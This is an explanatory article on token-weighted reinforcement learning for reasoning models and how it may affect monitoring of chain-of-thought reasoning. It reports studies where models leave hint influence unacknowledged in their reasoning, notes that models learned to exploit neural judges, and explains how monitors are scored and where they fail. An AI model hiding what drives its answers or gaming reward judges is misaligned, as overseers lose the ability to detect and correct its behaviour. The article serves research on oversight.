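# Weighting reinforcement learning updates by token importance, and what this does to the monitorability of reasoning

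## How reinforcement learning trains reasoning models, and what monitors read

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and an update to the model's parameters makes the successful attempts more likely. The usual method gives every word of an attempt the same credit or blame. Since 2025, researchers have proposed forms of token weighting that concentrate the update on a minority of words, chosen either because the model was uncertain at those points or because later text depends on them.

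People and automated monitors also read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, sabotage or an undisclosed influence on the answer. The reasoning helps them only if it contains the relevant information in a form they can follow. Token weighting could affect this because it changes which parts of the text training acts on.

### Tokens and the chain of thought

A language model operates on tokens: words, fragments of words, digits and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. For any text so far, the model computes a score $z_j$ for each token $j$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token:

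$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ below 1 sharpens the distribution and a temperature above 1 flattens it. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. After "2 + 2 =", almost all the probability falls on "4". At the end of a line of algebra, the probability may spread across "so", "but" and "wait", each of which leads to a different continuation. Token entropy measures this spread, and some token weighting methods use it to choose which tokens to train on.

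The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Training that makes a response more likely therefore combines a separate adjustment for each token, and a developer can scale each adjustment up or down.

The chain of thought (CoT) is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Its intermediate results become part of the model's input, so later tokens can build on them. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how an early reasoning model with downloadable parameters and its precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, were trained. DeepSeek-AI used a fixed template to instruct the precursor to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another.

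### One training step with GRPO

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer. The check compares a mathematics answer with a known result or runs code against test cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also received a reward for using the tags correctly, but no reward was based on the content of its reasoning. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer.

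DeepSeek-AI used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model, seen as a rule for choosing the next token.

1. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same question. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16.
2. The automatic check gives each response $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from $r_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation.
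4. Every token $t$ in response $i$ receives the result as its advantage:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage measures how far a response's reward is above or below a baseline, here the average of its group. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct response an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about -0.58. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample formula gives 1.5 and -0.5.) The success counts for more than any single failure because it was rarer. With three right answers and one wrong, each success would have an advantage of about 0.58 and the failure about -1.73.

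If all the responses in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no reward signal. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, keeps only groups that contain both outcomes. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses DAPO as its baseline. Because the advantages depend on comparison within the group, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per question than related algorithms use, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

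GRPO then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase an objective built from one term per token:

$$J_{i,t} = \min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\big]-\beta\, D_{KL}$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_i$ is a response, and $\pi$ is the probability a model assigns to a token. The objective averages $J_{i,t}$ over the tokens of each response, then over the $G$ responses in the group, and then over questions.

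**The ratio** $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the response. It starts at 1. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 8,192 responses at a time and was updated after each of 16 batches, so by the last batch the model differed from the one that wrote the responses. Multiplying the ratio by the advantage creates the basic incentive to raise the probability of tokens in good responses and lower it for tokens in bad ones.

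**The clip and the minimum** together limit how far one set of responses can move a token's probability. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token in the correct response has already become 1.5 times as likely. The unclipped term is 1.5 × 1.73, about 2.60, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 1.73, about 2.08. The minimum is 2.08, which no longer changes with the ratio, so the token gets no further push. A token in a wrong response stops being pushed down once its probability falls below 0.8 times its original value. If its probability has risen instead, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the token is still pushed down. The value of $\varepsilon$ varies widely in practice, and the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used $\varepsilon = 10$. DeepSeek-AI found that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and that a high one can make training unstable.

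Averaging the loss within a response divides it by the response's length in tokens, so each token in a long response gets less weight than one in a short response. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which gives every token the same weight.

**The penalty.** $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually an earlier copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. In the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, $\beta$ was 0.001, and a copy of the current model replaced the reference every 400 steps. Because the reference kept changing, the penalty could slow drift but not keep the model near its starting point. DAPO omits this penalty.

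*DeepSeek-R1* uses a single ratio for the whole response. The per-token form above comes from *DeepSeekMath* and is the natural place to weight individual tokens.

### Equal credit in a long response

Credit assignment means deciding how much of a response's reward or blame each token receives. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter responses. It works less well as responses get longer, and an easy school problem takes about 500 tokens while a hard competition problem can take more than 30,000.

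In a correct response of 20,000 tokens, the model might follow a false lead for 6,000 tokens before noticing the error and starting again. With the rewards from the earlier example, every token of the false lead gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as the token that began the recovery. In a wrong response, thousands of correct steps before a single mistake all get -0.58.

Uniform credit works at all because errors of this kind partly cancel. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if four responses of similar length open with the same phrase, their effects on that phrase's probability roughly cancel. Once the responses diverge, the errors no longer cancel within the group, and a useful signal emerges only on average, over many questions and steps. If only a few tokens in 20,000 determined the outcome, most of each update is noise.

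Tokens with the same advantage can also receive updates of different sizes. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1 - p$ (at $T = 1$), where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. The advantage is multiplied by 0.001 for a token chosen with probability 0.999, and by 0.7 for one chosen with probability 0.3. Ordinary GRPO therefore already acts more strongly at uncertain positions, and a method that deliberately selects those positions strengthens this tendency.

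Credit can be assigned more finely, but the methods for doing so have drawbacks. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward at each token. GRPO omits that network to save memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* adds that accurate estimates at every token may be hard to learn when only the last token receives a reward. A developer can also train a judge to score each reasoning step, but DeepSeek-AI avoided neural judges for reasoning tasks because it had observed that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

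Token weighting keeps the single reward but changes how it is distributed across tokens. It multiplies each token's update by a factor $w_{i,t}$, in effect replacing $\hat{A}_{i,t}$ with $w_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t}$. The factor comes from an importance signal, which is any number computed from the model that ranks tokens by how much they matter. A factor that can only be 0 or 1 is called a mask. Ordinary GRPO sets every factor to 1. The premise that some tokens matter more than others has some support, since Wang and colleagues found that most tokens complete a phrase or expression while a minority determine the direction of the argument.

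A token's actual contribution is harder to establish. Zhang defines credit as a difference in expected reward, which can be estimated by restoring the state just before the token, letting the model continue once from the actual token and once from an alternative, and comparing the results over many repetitions. Doing this for every token of a long response would take an enormous amount of compute. An importance signal is a substitute for this measurement, and how well it matches has to be tested by experiment, possibly more than once in the same training run.

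### Why anyone expects the chain of thought to be informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for reading chains of thought and the reasons this might stop working. The current concern largely dates from this position paper, which had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

Their case rests partly on necessity. Nearly all large language models use the transformer architecture, in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers and can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token. A sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, where the model could manage without writing anything, the case rests on propensity, the tendency of models to write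 their reasoning down anyway. Monitoring that relies on this tendency can catch some misbehaviour, but a chain of thought that shows none is weak evidence of safety.

Neither consideration ensures that a person can understand what passes through the text. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on the habits of natural language that a model acquires from human writing before reinforcement learning begins. They list several things that could wear those habits away or make them irrelevant:

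- much larger amounts of reinforcement learning on outcomes alone, which gives no incentive to stay readable
- rewards computed from the chain of thought itself, such as a bonus for brevity
- indirect pressure, because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer
- new architectures that reason without text.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that random noise in the updates could cause drift even without an incentive. Token weighting fits none of these descriptions neatly. As in ordinary RLVR, the reward doesn't depend on what the chain of thought contains, but token weighting trains some tokens in the chain more strongly than others.

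Ordinary RLVR has made some reasoning harder to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language and accepted slightly lower performance. More recently, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

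### Monitorability, faithfulness and legibility

Monitorability is how well an observer can detect chosen properties of a model's behaviour, here from its chain of thought. Faithfulness is how far the chain of thought reflects what determined the answer. Legibility is how well a human or another model can follow the text. The three often increase or decrease together, but a chain of thought can have one without another.

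Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, give the example of a model whose output is faithful but in French, paired with a monitor that cannot process French and so cannot use the information in the output. Monitorability in their sense is a property of the model and monitor together, so a better monitor can raise it without any change to the model.

A chain of thought can be monitorable without being fully faithful. For example, a model doing long multiplication may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its chain of thought then omits part of the computation, but a monitor that also knows the fact can still follow the working, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

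Reasoning can be legible without being monitorable. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three language models to judge another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It labelled 42% of the main model's analyses correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 53%. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a plainly worded but wrong explanation of how embedded null characters would overflow a buffer.

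Legibility is the easiest of these properties to score. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model rate it from 0, for gibberish or text in a different language from the prompt, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. They separately rated coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Confused or uninformative reasoning can score 4 for legibility, and a chain of thought in the wrong language can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A readable chain of thought after training is therefore only limited evidence that the model's reasoning can be monitored.

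Faithfulness is the hardest to establish because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as reasoning and compare the text with it. Li and colleagues would require evidence that the model's activations encode a stated step and that this encoding helps cause the output. Guan and colleagues argue that oversight seldom needs that much evidence, and that for most practical purposes it is enough if a monitor can tell whether the model is engaging in the behavior being checked for.

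### The hint test and g-mean²

The hint test is the most common experiment in this field. An experimenter adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor indicated answer D. The model answers the question with and without the hint. If it switches to D when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the monitor has to tell from the chain of thought whether the model used the hint. Anthropic compares this to slipping a student the answer before an exam and checking whether the student's written explanation admits it.

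The experiment tests faithfulness by measuring the share of hint-influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this work to 12 open-weight models and reported rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used its own version of the experiment and reported 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

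Two studies therefore report rates of 39% and 59% for the same model. Scoring alone can change the result. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates spanned 12.9 percentage points. So a before-and-after comparison of a training method is informative only if the hints and the grader stay the same. Young's data also show why monitors read the chain of thought, since a keyword count found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but about 28.6% of the answers shown to the user.

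Guan and colleagues score monitors with g-mean², which, unlike an acknowledgement rate, accounts for false alarms. It is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. The true positive rate is the share of cases the monitor flags among those with the property, and the true negative rate is the share it does not flag among those without it. A monitor with rates of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags each case with probability 0.5 scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

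They prefer g-mean² to F1 because F1 depends on how common the behaviour is. F1 is a standard score that combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct. If half of all responses involve cheating, a monitor with true positive and true negative rates of 0.99 has an F1 of 0.99. If one response in a hundred involves cheating, half of the same monitor's flags are false alarms and its F1 drops to about 0.66. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. Reinforcement learning changes how often a model cheats or follows a hint, so F1 could fall during training even if the chain of thought stayed as informative as before.

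The hint test has to account for the times the model would have answered D anyway. Suppose the model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 points, or about 71% of the D answers. Guan and colleagues give full marks for sensitivity to any monitor that flags at least that share, and a monitor that flags 60% gets 0.60/0.71, about 0.85. They calculate the true negative rate as the geometric mean of the rates with and without the hint, to keep a high rate in one condition from masking a low one in the other. The test can't be scored if the model never follows the hint.

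### What token weighting could change

Training with token weighting raises three questions for anyone who also wants to monitor the model's reasoning. Does the importance signal still identify the tokens that matter after training has acted on it? Does the reasoning move, for instance into tokens that the weights left out or into text that a reader cannot follow? Does the chain of thought stay faithful enough for a monitor to detect what it could detect before? No known study has both trained a model with token weighting and measured its monitorability, so the evidence on the last question has to come from ordinary reinforcement learning and from argument.

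## Choosing tokens by the model's uncertainty

Token entropy is the cheapest importance signal, because it needs only the next-token probabilities that the model has already produced. With $p_{t,j}$ for the probability of token $j$ at position $t$, the formula is:

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j}\,\ln p_{t,j}$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. A position where one token has all the probability has an entropy of 0. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, and an even choice among ten has 2.30 nats. Entropy describes the position before a token is drawn, so it doesn't depend on which token comes up. The same word can appear at a high-entropy position in one sentence and a low-entropy position in the next.

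### Where the uncertainty lies

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, answer the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, and computed the entropy of its next-token distribution at more than a million positions in its chains of thought. About half of the positions (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which in a choice between two tokens means that one has a probability of at least about 0.999. Only 20% were above 0.672 nats, roughly the entropy of a 60/40 choice.

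They then averaged the entropy for each token that appeared more than 100 times. The highest averages were for words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "unless", "thus" and "because", and for words that introduce an assumption or definition, such as "suppose" and "define". The lowest were for word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because the reasoning could go several ways from there.

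An experiment tested whether these positions matter for the answer by using one sampling temperature for the forking positions, where entropy was above 0.672 nats, and another for the rest. One temperature was held at 1 while the other varied. Lowering the temperature at the forking positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forking positions gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because when a token already has a probability of 0.999, lowering the temperature changes almost nothing, and raising it a lot mostly adds misspellings and wrong digits.

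*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a more direct intervention. The experimenters replaced the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each solution with random alternatives, then separately did the same with the lowest 5%. Accuracy fell more than 3.5 times as far when they replaced the high-entropy tokens. This is perhaps surprising, since a random token is more out of place where only one token fits. They hypothesize that the model can often repair a damaged routine step from the surrounding text, while changing a token where the reasoning could branch redirects everything after it.

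### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Wang and colleagues turned this observation into a mask. Their objective is that of DAPO, the GRPO variant described earlier, with one extra factor:

$$J = \frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \mathbb{1}\big[H_{i,t}\ge\tau_\rho\big]\,\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{low},\,1+\varepsilon_{high})\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\big]$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the token's entropy is at least the threshold $\tau_\rho$ and 0 otherwise. (The subscript $\rho$ is the share of tokens to keep, not the probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$.) The training program sets the threshold separately for each batch so that the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy pass. Because the threshold applies to a whole batch, a response keeps many tokens if the model was often uncertain while generating it, and few if the model was mostly confident.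 The other 80% of tokens stay in the text, and later tokens still depend on them, but they contribute nothing to the gradient.

The choice of tokens matters for monitoring because the mask trains the model directly on connectives and assumptions, but hardly at all on the expressions it uses to write down intermediate results.

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models, which had not yet had any reasoning training, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared the mask with plain DAPO on six mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 16 answers per question. Each cell gives the result for plain DAPO and then for the mask:

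| Base model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

Discarding four fifths of the gradient terms did not harm the smallest model and improved the two larger ones. The largest gain, 11 points on AIME 2025, is uncertain because the benchmark has only 30 questions, so 11 points is about three questions, and the results don't include the spread across repeated training runs. On MATH500 and Minerva, the 32B model gained only 0.5 and 0.1 points. Even after training only on mathematics, the 32B model scored higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with a mask that kept 10% or 20% of tokens than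 with all tokens.

The 8B model performed about equally well when trained on the top 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens. The larger models did slightly worse at 10% than at 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens. Training the 8B model on the bottom 80% substantially reduced its accuracy, despite using four times as many tokens as the 20% mask. The 20% mask also kept the model's average entropy higher during training than the other settings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mask works by preserving exploration, the tendency to keep trying different approaches, and that the 8B model lacks the capacity to benefit much from this.

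Response length complicates that explanation, because all three models wrote longer responses with the mask, and a longer response gives a model more room to check and correct itself. Length can't explain all of the gain, since the 8B model's responses grew by 37% while its score rose by half a point, and the 14B model's responses grew the most while the 32B model's accuracy rose the most. But Wang and colleagues had no baseline matched for length. When they raised the 32B model's response limit from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training, its AIME 2024 score rose further, from 63.5% to 68.1%.

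Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B got about 1% of the training problems right under DAPO and often repeated words, so Wang and colleagues first had to train it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. After that, the mask did better than plain DAPO, but both versions scored so low on AIME 2024 that they consider the result less convincing than the Qwen ones.

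### Random masks and attempts at replication

A mask could help simply because it trains on fewer tokens, which might slow down harmful changes. The natural control is a random mask of the same size. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, ran this control with a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, training it three times in each setting. They did so for text mathematics, scored on AIME 2024, and for visual reasoning, scored as the average of five benchmarks with questions about images:

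| Share of tokens trained | Text, highest entropy | Text, random | Visual, highest entropy | Visual, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.67 | 14.13 | 56.12 | 55.75 |
| 20% | 21.38 | 16.42 | 56.24 | 56.04 |
| 40% | 19.95 | 16.06 | 56.51 | 56.06 |
| 80% | 19.61 | 17.40 | 56.20 | 56.07 |
| 100% | 19.98 | – | 56.53 | – |

On text, training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy clearly works better than training on a random 20%. The three high-entropy runs scored between 20.0 and 22.5, and the three random runs between 15.6 and 17.2. The advantage over training on all tokens is much less certain, because the all-token runs scored between 19.4 and 20.6, which overlaps with the high-entropy range. This fits the 8B result above, where the mask matched full training without clearly beating it.

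The advantage disappeared on images, where no entropy mask beat full training on average and none beat a random mask by more than half a point. In a second experiment with more training data, the 20% mask scored 56.54 against 57.11 for full training, and with a 3-billion-parameter model it scored 48.18 against 50.02.

Jin and colleagues traced the problem to tokens that depend on the image. To find these tokens, they added noise to the image and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. Many of the tokens had low entropy, because a clear picture leaves little doubt about what it shows. The top 20% of tokens by entropy included only 59% of the top 20% by dependence on the image. A score that multiplies the two measures raised the result to 58.82. The same weakness could affect anything a model reads confidently from its prompt, such as a hint in the hint test, but Jin and colleagues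 tested only images.

*TIP* (2026) reports another limit in on-policy distillation, where a smaller model writes text and then learns to match a larger model's probabilities for it. Training on only the half of the tokens with the highest entropy matched or beat training on all tokens on most benchmarks. Accuracy on MATH rose from 76.7% to 78.6% for a small Qwen3 model and from 71.0% to 74.0% for a Llama model. Keeping fewer tokens often made performance worse than training on all of them. The discarded tokens included some where the small model was confident and the larger one disagreed. Entropy cannot identify these tokens because it doesn't measure whether the model is right.

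There are no known outright failures to replicate the mask on text mathematics. The failures so far involve other kinds of input and stricter token selection.

### Adding entropy to the advantage

A mask treats a token just below the threshold as worthless and one just above it as fully deserving. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, instead keep every token and add a bonus to its advantage:

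$$\hat{A}^{\,shaped}_{t} = \hat{A}_t + \min\left(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{\kappa}\right)$$

With GRPO, the settings are $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\kappa = 2$. The second term in the brackets caps the bonus at half the size of the advantage, so the bonus can never make a negative advantage positive. In the earlier group of one correct response and three wrong ones, a token at a position with an entropy of 0.69 nats gets a bonus of 0.28. In the correct response, this raises the token's advantage from 1.73 to 2.01, so the token is reinforced more strongly. In a wrong response, it raises the advantage from -0.58 to -0.30, which cuts the penalty roughly in half.

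The training program treats the entropy in this formula as a fixed number, so the update doesn't directly push the model to become more uncertain. An entropy regulariser, a more traditional technique, does so by making entropy part of the objective. When Cheng and colleagues tried one, the model's entropy spiked after 1,500 steps and training became unstable. With their bonus, entropy ended lower than in ordinary GRPO, at 0.17 nats against 0.34 after 2,000 steps. They explain that a stronger update on a token chosen under uncertainty makes the model more confident of that choice next time, which shrinks the bonus.

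The bonus improved accuracy modestly. With GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, it added 0.7 to 3.2 points on four mathematics benchmarks. The effect on Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts is right, was larger but less consistent. On AIME 2024 with 256 attempts, the untrained model reached 66.7%, ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%, and adding the bonus raised it to 56.7%. With the mathematics version of the model, the bonus lowered the same measure from 83.3% to 80.0%. Responses again became longer. Cheng and colleagues also tried Llama models, but stopped using them because the models stopped writing intermediate reasoning within a few iterations of ordinary GRPO or PPO.

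The reason the bonus helps is less clear than the formula makes it look. In the simplest form of the update, a bonus that depends only on the position has no effect on average. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. The likelier token is sampled 70% of the time, and the bonus then pushes its score up in proportion to 1 - 0.7 = 0.3. The other 30% of the time, the bonus pushes that same score down in proportion to 0.7, so the pushes cancel on average. A systematic effect has to come from something else, such as the cap, which is tighter for small advantages than for large ones. The effect of a factor that multiplies the advantage, such as a mask, does not cancel in this way.

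Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) independently tested the entropy bonus in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*. On Qwen2.5-7B, plain GRPO averaged 51.3% over five benchmarks, random token weights 51.1%, and the entropy bonus 52.5%. On two other Qwen models, the bonus gained 0.6 and 1.1 points over plain GRPO. The effect seems to be real, but it is only about a point. They also object that the bonus changes the total size of the update, because a long response with many uncertain tokens receives more of it. Their own method avoids this by rescaling the token weights within each response to average 1.

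*GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) reports better results for another graded scheme, which shapes the reward continuously by entropy. The scheme beat both plain DAPO and DAPO with the forking-token mask in every configuration tested. It raised Pass@32 on AIME 2024 by 29.4 points for a 7B model and 9.9 points for a 32B model. Wang and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with larger models gaining more, although they measured average accuracy rather than Pass@32.

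### Entropy as a ceiling on credit

There is also a theoretical reason to look at uncertain tokens. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a token deserves credit if knowing the final result would change one's estimate of how likely that token was. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "so" or "but", and succeeds 80% of the time after "so" and 20% after "but". Then 80% of successful responses will contain "so", and learning that a response succeeded raises the probability of "so" from 0.5 to 0.8.

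The average size of this shift, over both results, is the mutual information between the next token $o_t$ and the reward $r$, given the preceding text $s_t$. It equals the uncertainty about the token before the result is known minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

$$I(o_t; r\mid s_t) = H(o_t\mid s_t) - H(o_t\mid s_t, r)\ \le\ H_t$$

The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty cannot be negative. In the example, the mutual information is about 0.19 nats, and its upper limit, the entropy, is 0.69. If "so" and "but" led to success equally often, the mutual information would be zero, but the entropy would still be 0.69. High entropy therefore means that a token could carry a lot of credit, and He and colleagues do not treat it as an estimate of how much credit the token actually carries.

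The bound supports dropping tokens with very low entropy, but it gives little guidance on how to weight the rest. Mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of the reward, which is at most 0.69 nats when the reward is either right or wrong. The threshold that Wang and colleagues measured, 0.672, is already close to that limit. Entropy above the threshold barely increases the maximum possible mutual information, so the bound gives no reason to weight a token with 2 nats of entropy more than one with 0.7.

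Tokens the model is confident about may still influence the answer. Li, Kang and colleagues tested this by replacing a token with the model's second choice and letting the model finish the solution. If a correct answer became wrong, they counted the original token as decisive. Across 500 solutions, ranking tokens by entropy found fewer of the decisive ones than ranking them by their measured effect on the predicted answer. This result is compatible with the bound, because a token with a probability of 0.999 may be essential to the solution, but the model so rarely writes anything else there that reinforcement learning has almost no failures to compare it with.

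He et al. tested the bound's implications by splitting tokens into four groups, based on whether the response succeeded or failed and whether the token's entropy was above or below average. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group at a time.

- **Successful responses.** Training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average accuracy on AIME 2024 as training on high-entropy ones. Pass@32 was 12% lower, and the model's entropy collapsed.
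- **Failed responses.** Training on high-entropy tokens converged about 1.5 times as fast as training on low-entropy ones, and reached a higher average accuracy. Both kept more entropy than training on successes did.

HAPO strengthens both credit and blame at tokens where the model is uncertain and weakens both where it is confident. With the paper's settings, this changes a token's advantage by at most 10%. The paper describes its results only as competitive with other entropy-based methods.

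The sign of the advantage also affects whether an update raises or lowers the model's uncertainty. In *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for how a small update changes the entropy at a position. If the model gives one token a 70% probability and another 30%, rewarding the likelier token lowers the entropy, and rewarding the other raises it by 7/3 as much. Penalising the tokens reverses both effects. When they trained only on updates that lower entropy, accuracy improved early, but the model then stopped exploring. When they trained only on updates that raise entropy, the model kept exploring but learned less. Their method uses both kinds and adjusts the balance during training. A mask based on entropy alone cannot tell the two kinds apart, because it ignores the sign of the advantage and which token was sampled.

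### When high entropy is not a close call

Entropy depends on every token in the distribution, including very unlikely ones, so it can be high even when the model strongly favours one token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over 1,000 others. The likely token contributes $-0.9 \ln 0.9$, about 0.09 nats, and the others together contribute $-0.1 \ln 0.0001$, about 0.92. The total is 1.02 nats, well above the 0.69 nats of an even choice between two tokens.

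Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measure uncertainty by the gap between the two most likely tokens instead. In their method, MCPO, the margin is $M = p_1 - p_2$. A margin of 0.9 or more gives a score $h$ of 0, a margin of 0.3 or less gives a score of 1, and the score is linear in between. Three positions show how the two signals differ:

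| Probabilities at the position | Entropy (nats) | Passes a threshold of 0.672? | Margin | Margin score $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, rest spread over 1,000 tokens | 1.02 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | Yes | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.61 | No | 0.40 | 0.83 |

An entropy mask with this threshold would train on the first position, where one option is the clear favourite, and drop the third, where the model picks the second option three times in ten. Selecting by margin score would drop the first and keep the third. How often real models produce a distribution like the first is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two measures with synthetic distributions, in which positions with the same margin can differ by several nats of entropy.

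MCPO gives each token in a successful response a weight of $4^{h}$, and each token in a failed one a weight of $4^{-h}$. It then divides the weights by their average, which keeps the response's mean advantage unchanged. If the three positions above made up a whole successful response, their weights would be 0.37, 1.47 and 1.17. In a failed response they would be 1.92, 0.48 and 0.60, so the token the model was confident about would receive most of the penalty.

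The methods agree that uncertain tokens deserve more of the credit for a success, but not on what to do with failures:

| Method | Uncertain token in a successful response | Uncertain token in a failed response |
|---|---|---|
| Mask (Wang and colleagues) | Full credit, masked tokens get none | Full blame, masked tokens get none |
| Entropy bonus (Cheng and colleagues) | Up to 50% more credit | Up to 50% less blame |
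| HAPO (He and colleagues) | Up to 10% more credit | Up to 10% more blame |
| MCPO (Liu and colleagues) | Up to 4 times the credit of a confident token | As little as a quarter of the blame of a confident token |

The four-group experiment supports penalising uncertain tokens in failed responses, since training on them worked better than training on the confident ones. But Liu and colleagues hypothesise that uncertain tokens often begin new steps of reasoning, so penalising them would teach the model to take fewer such steps and give shorter answers.

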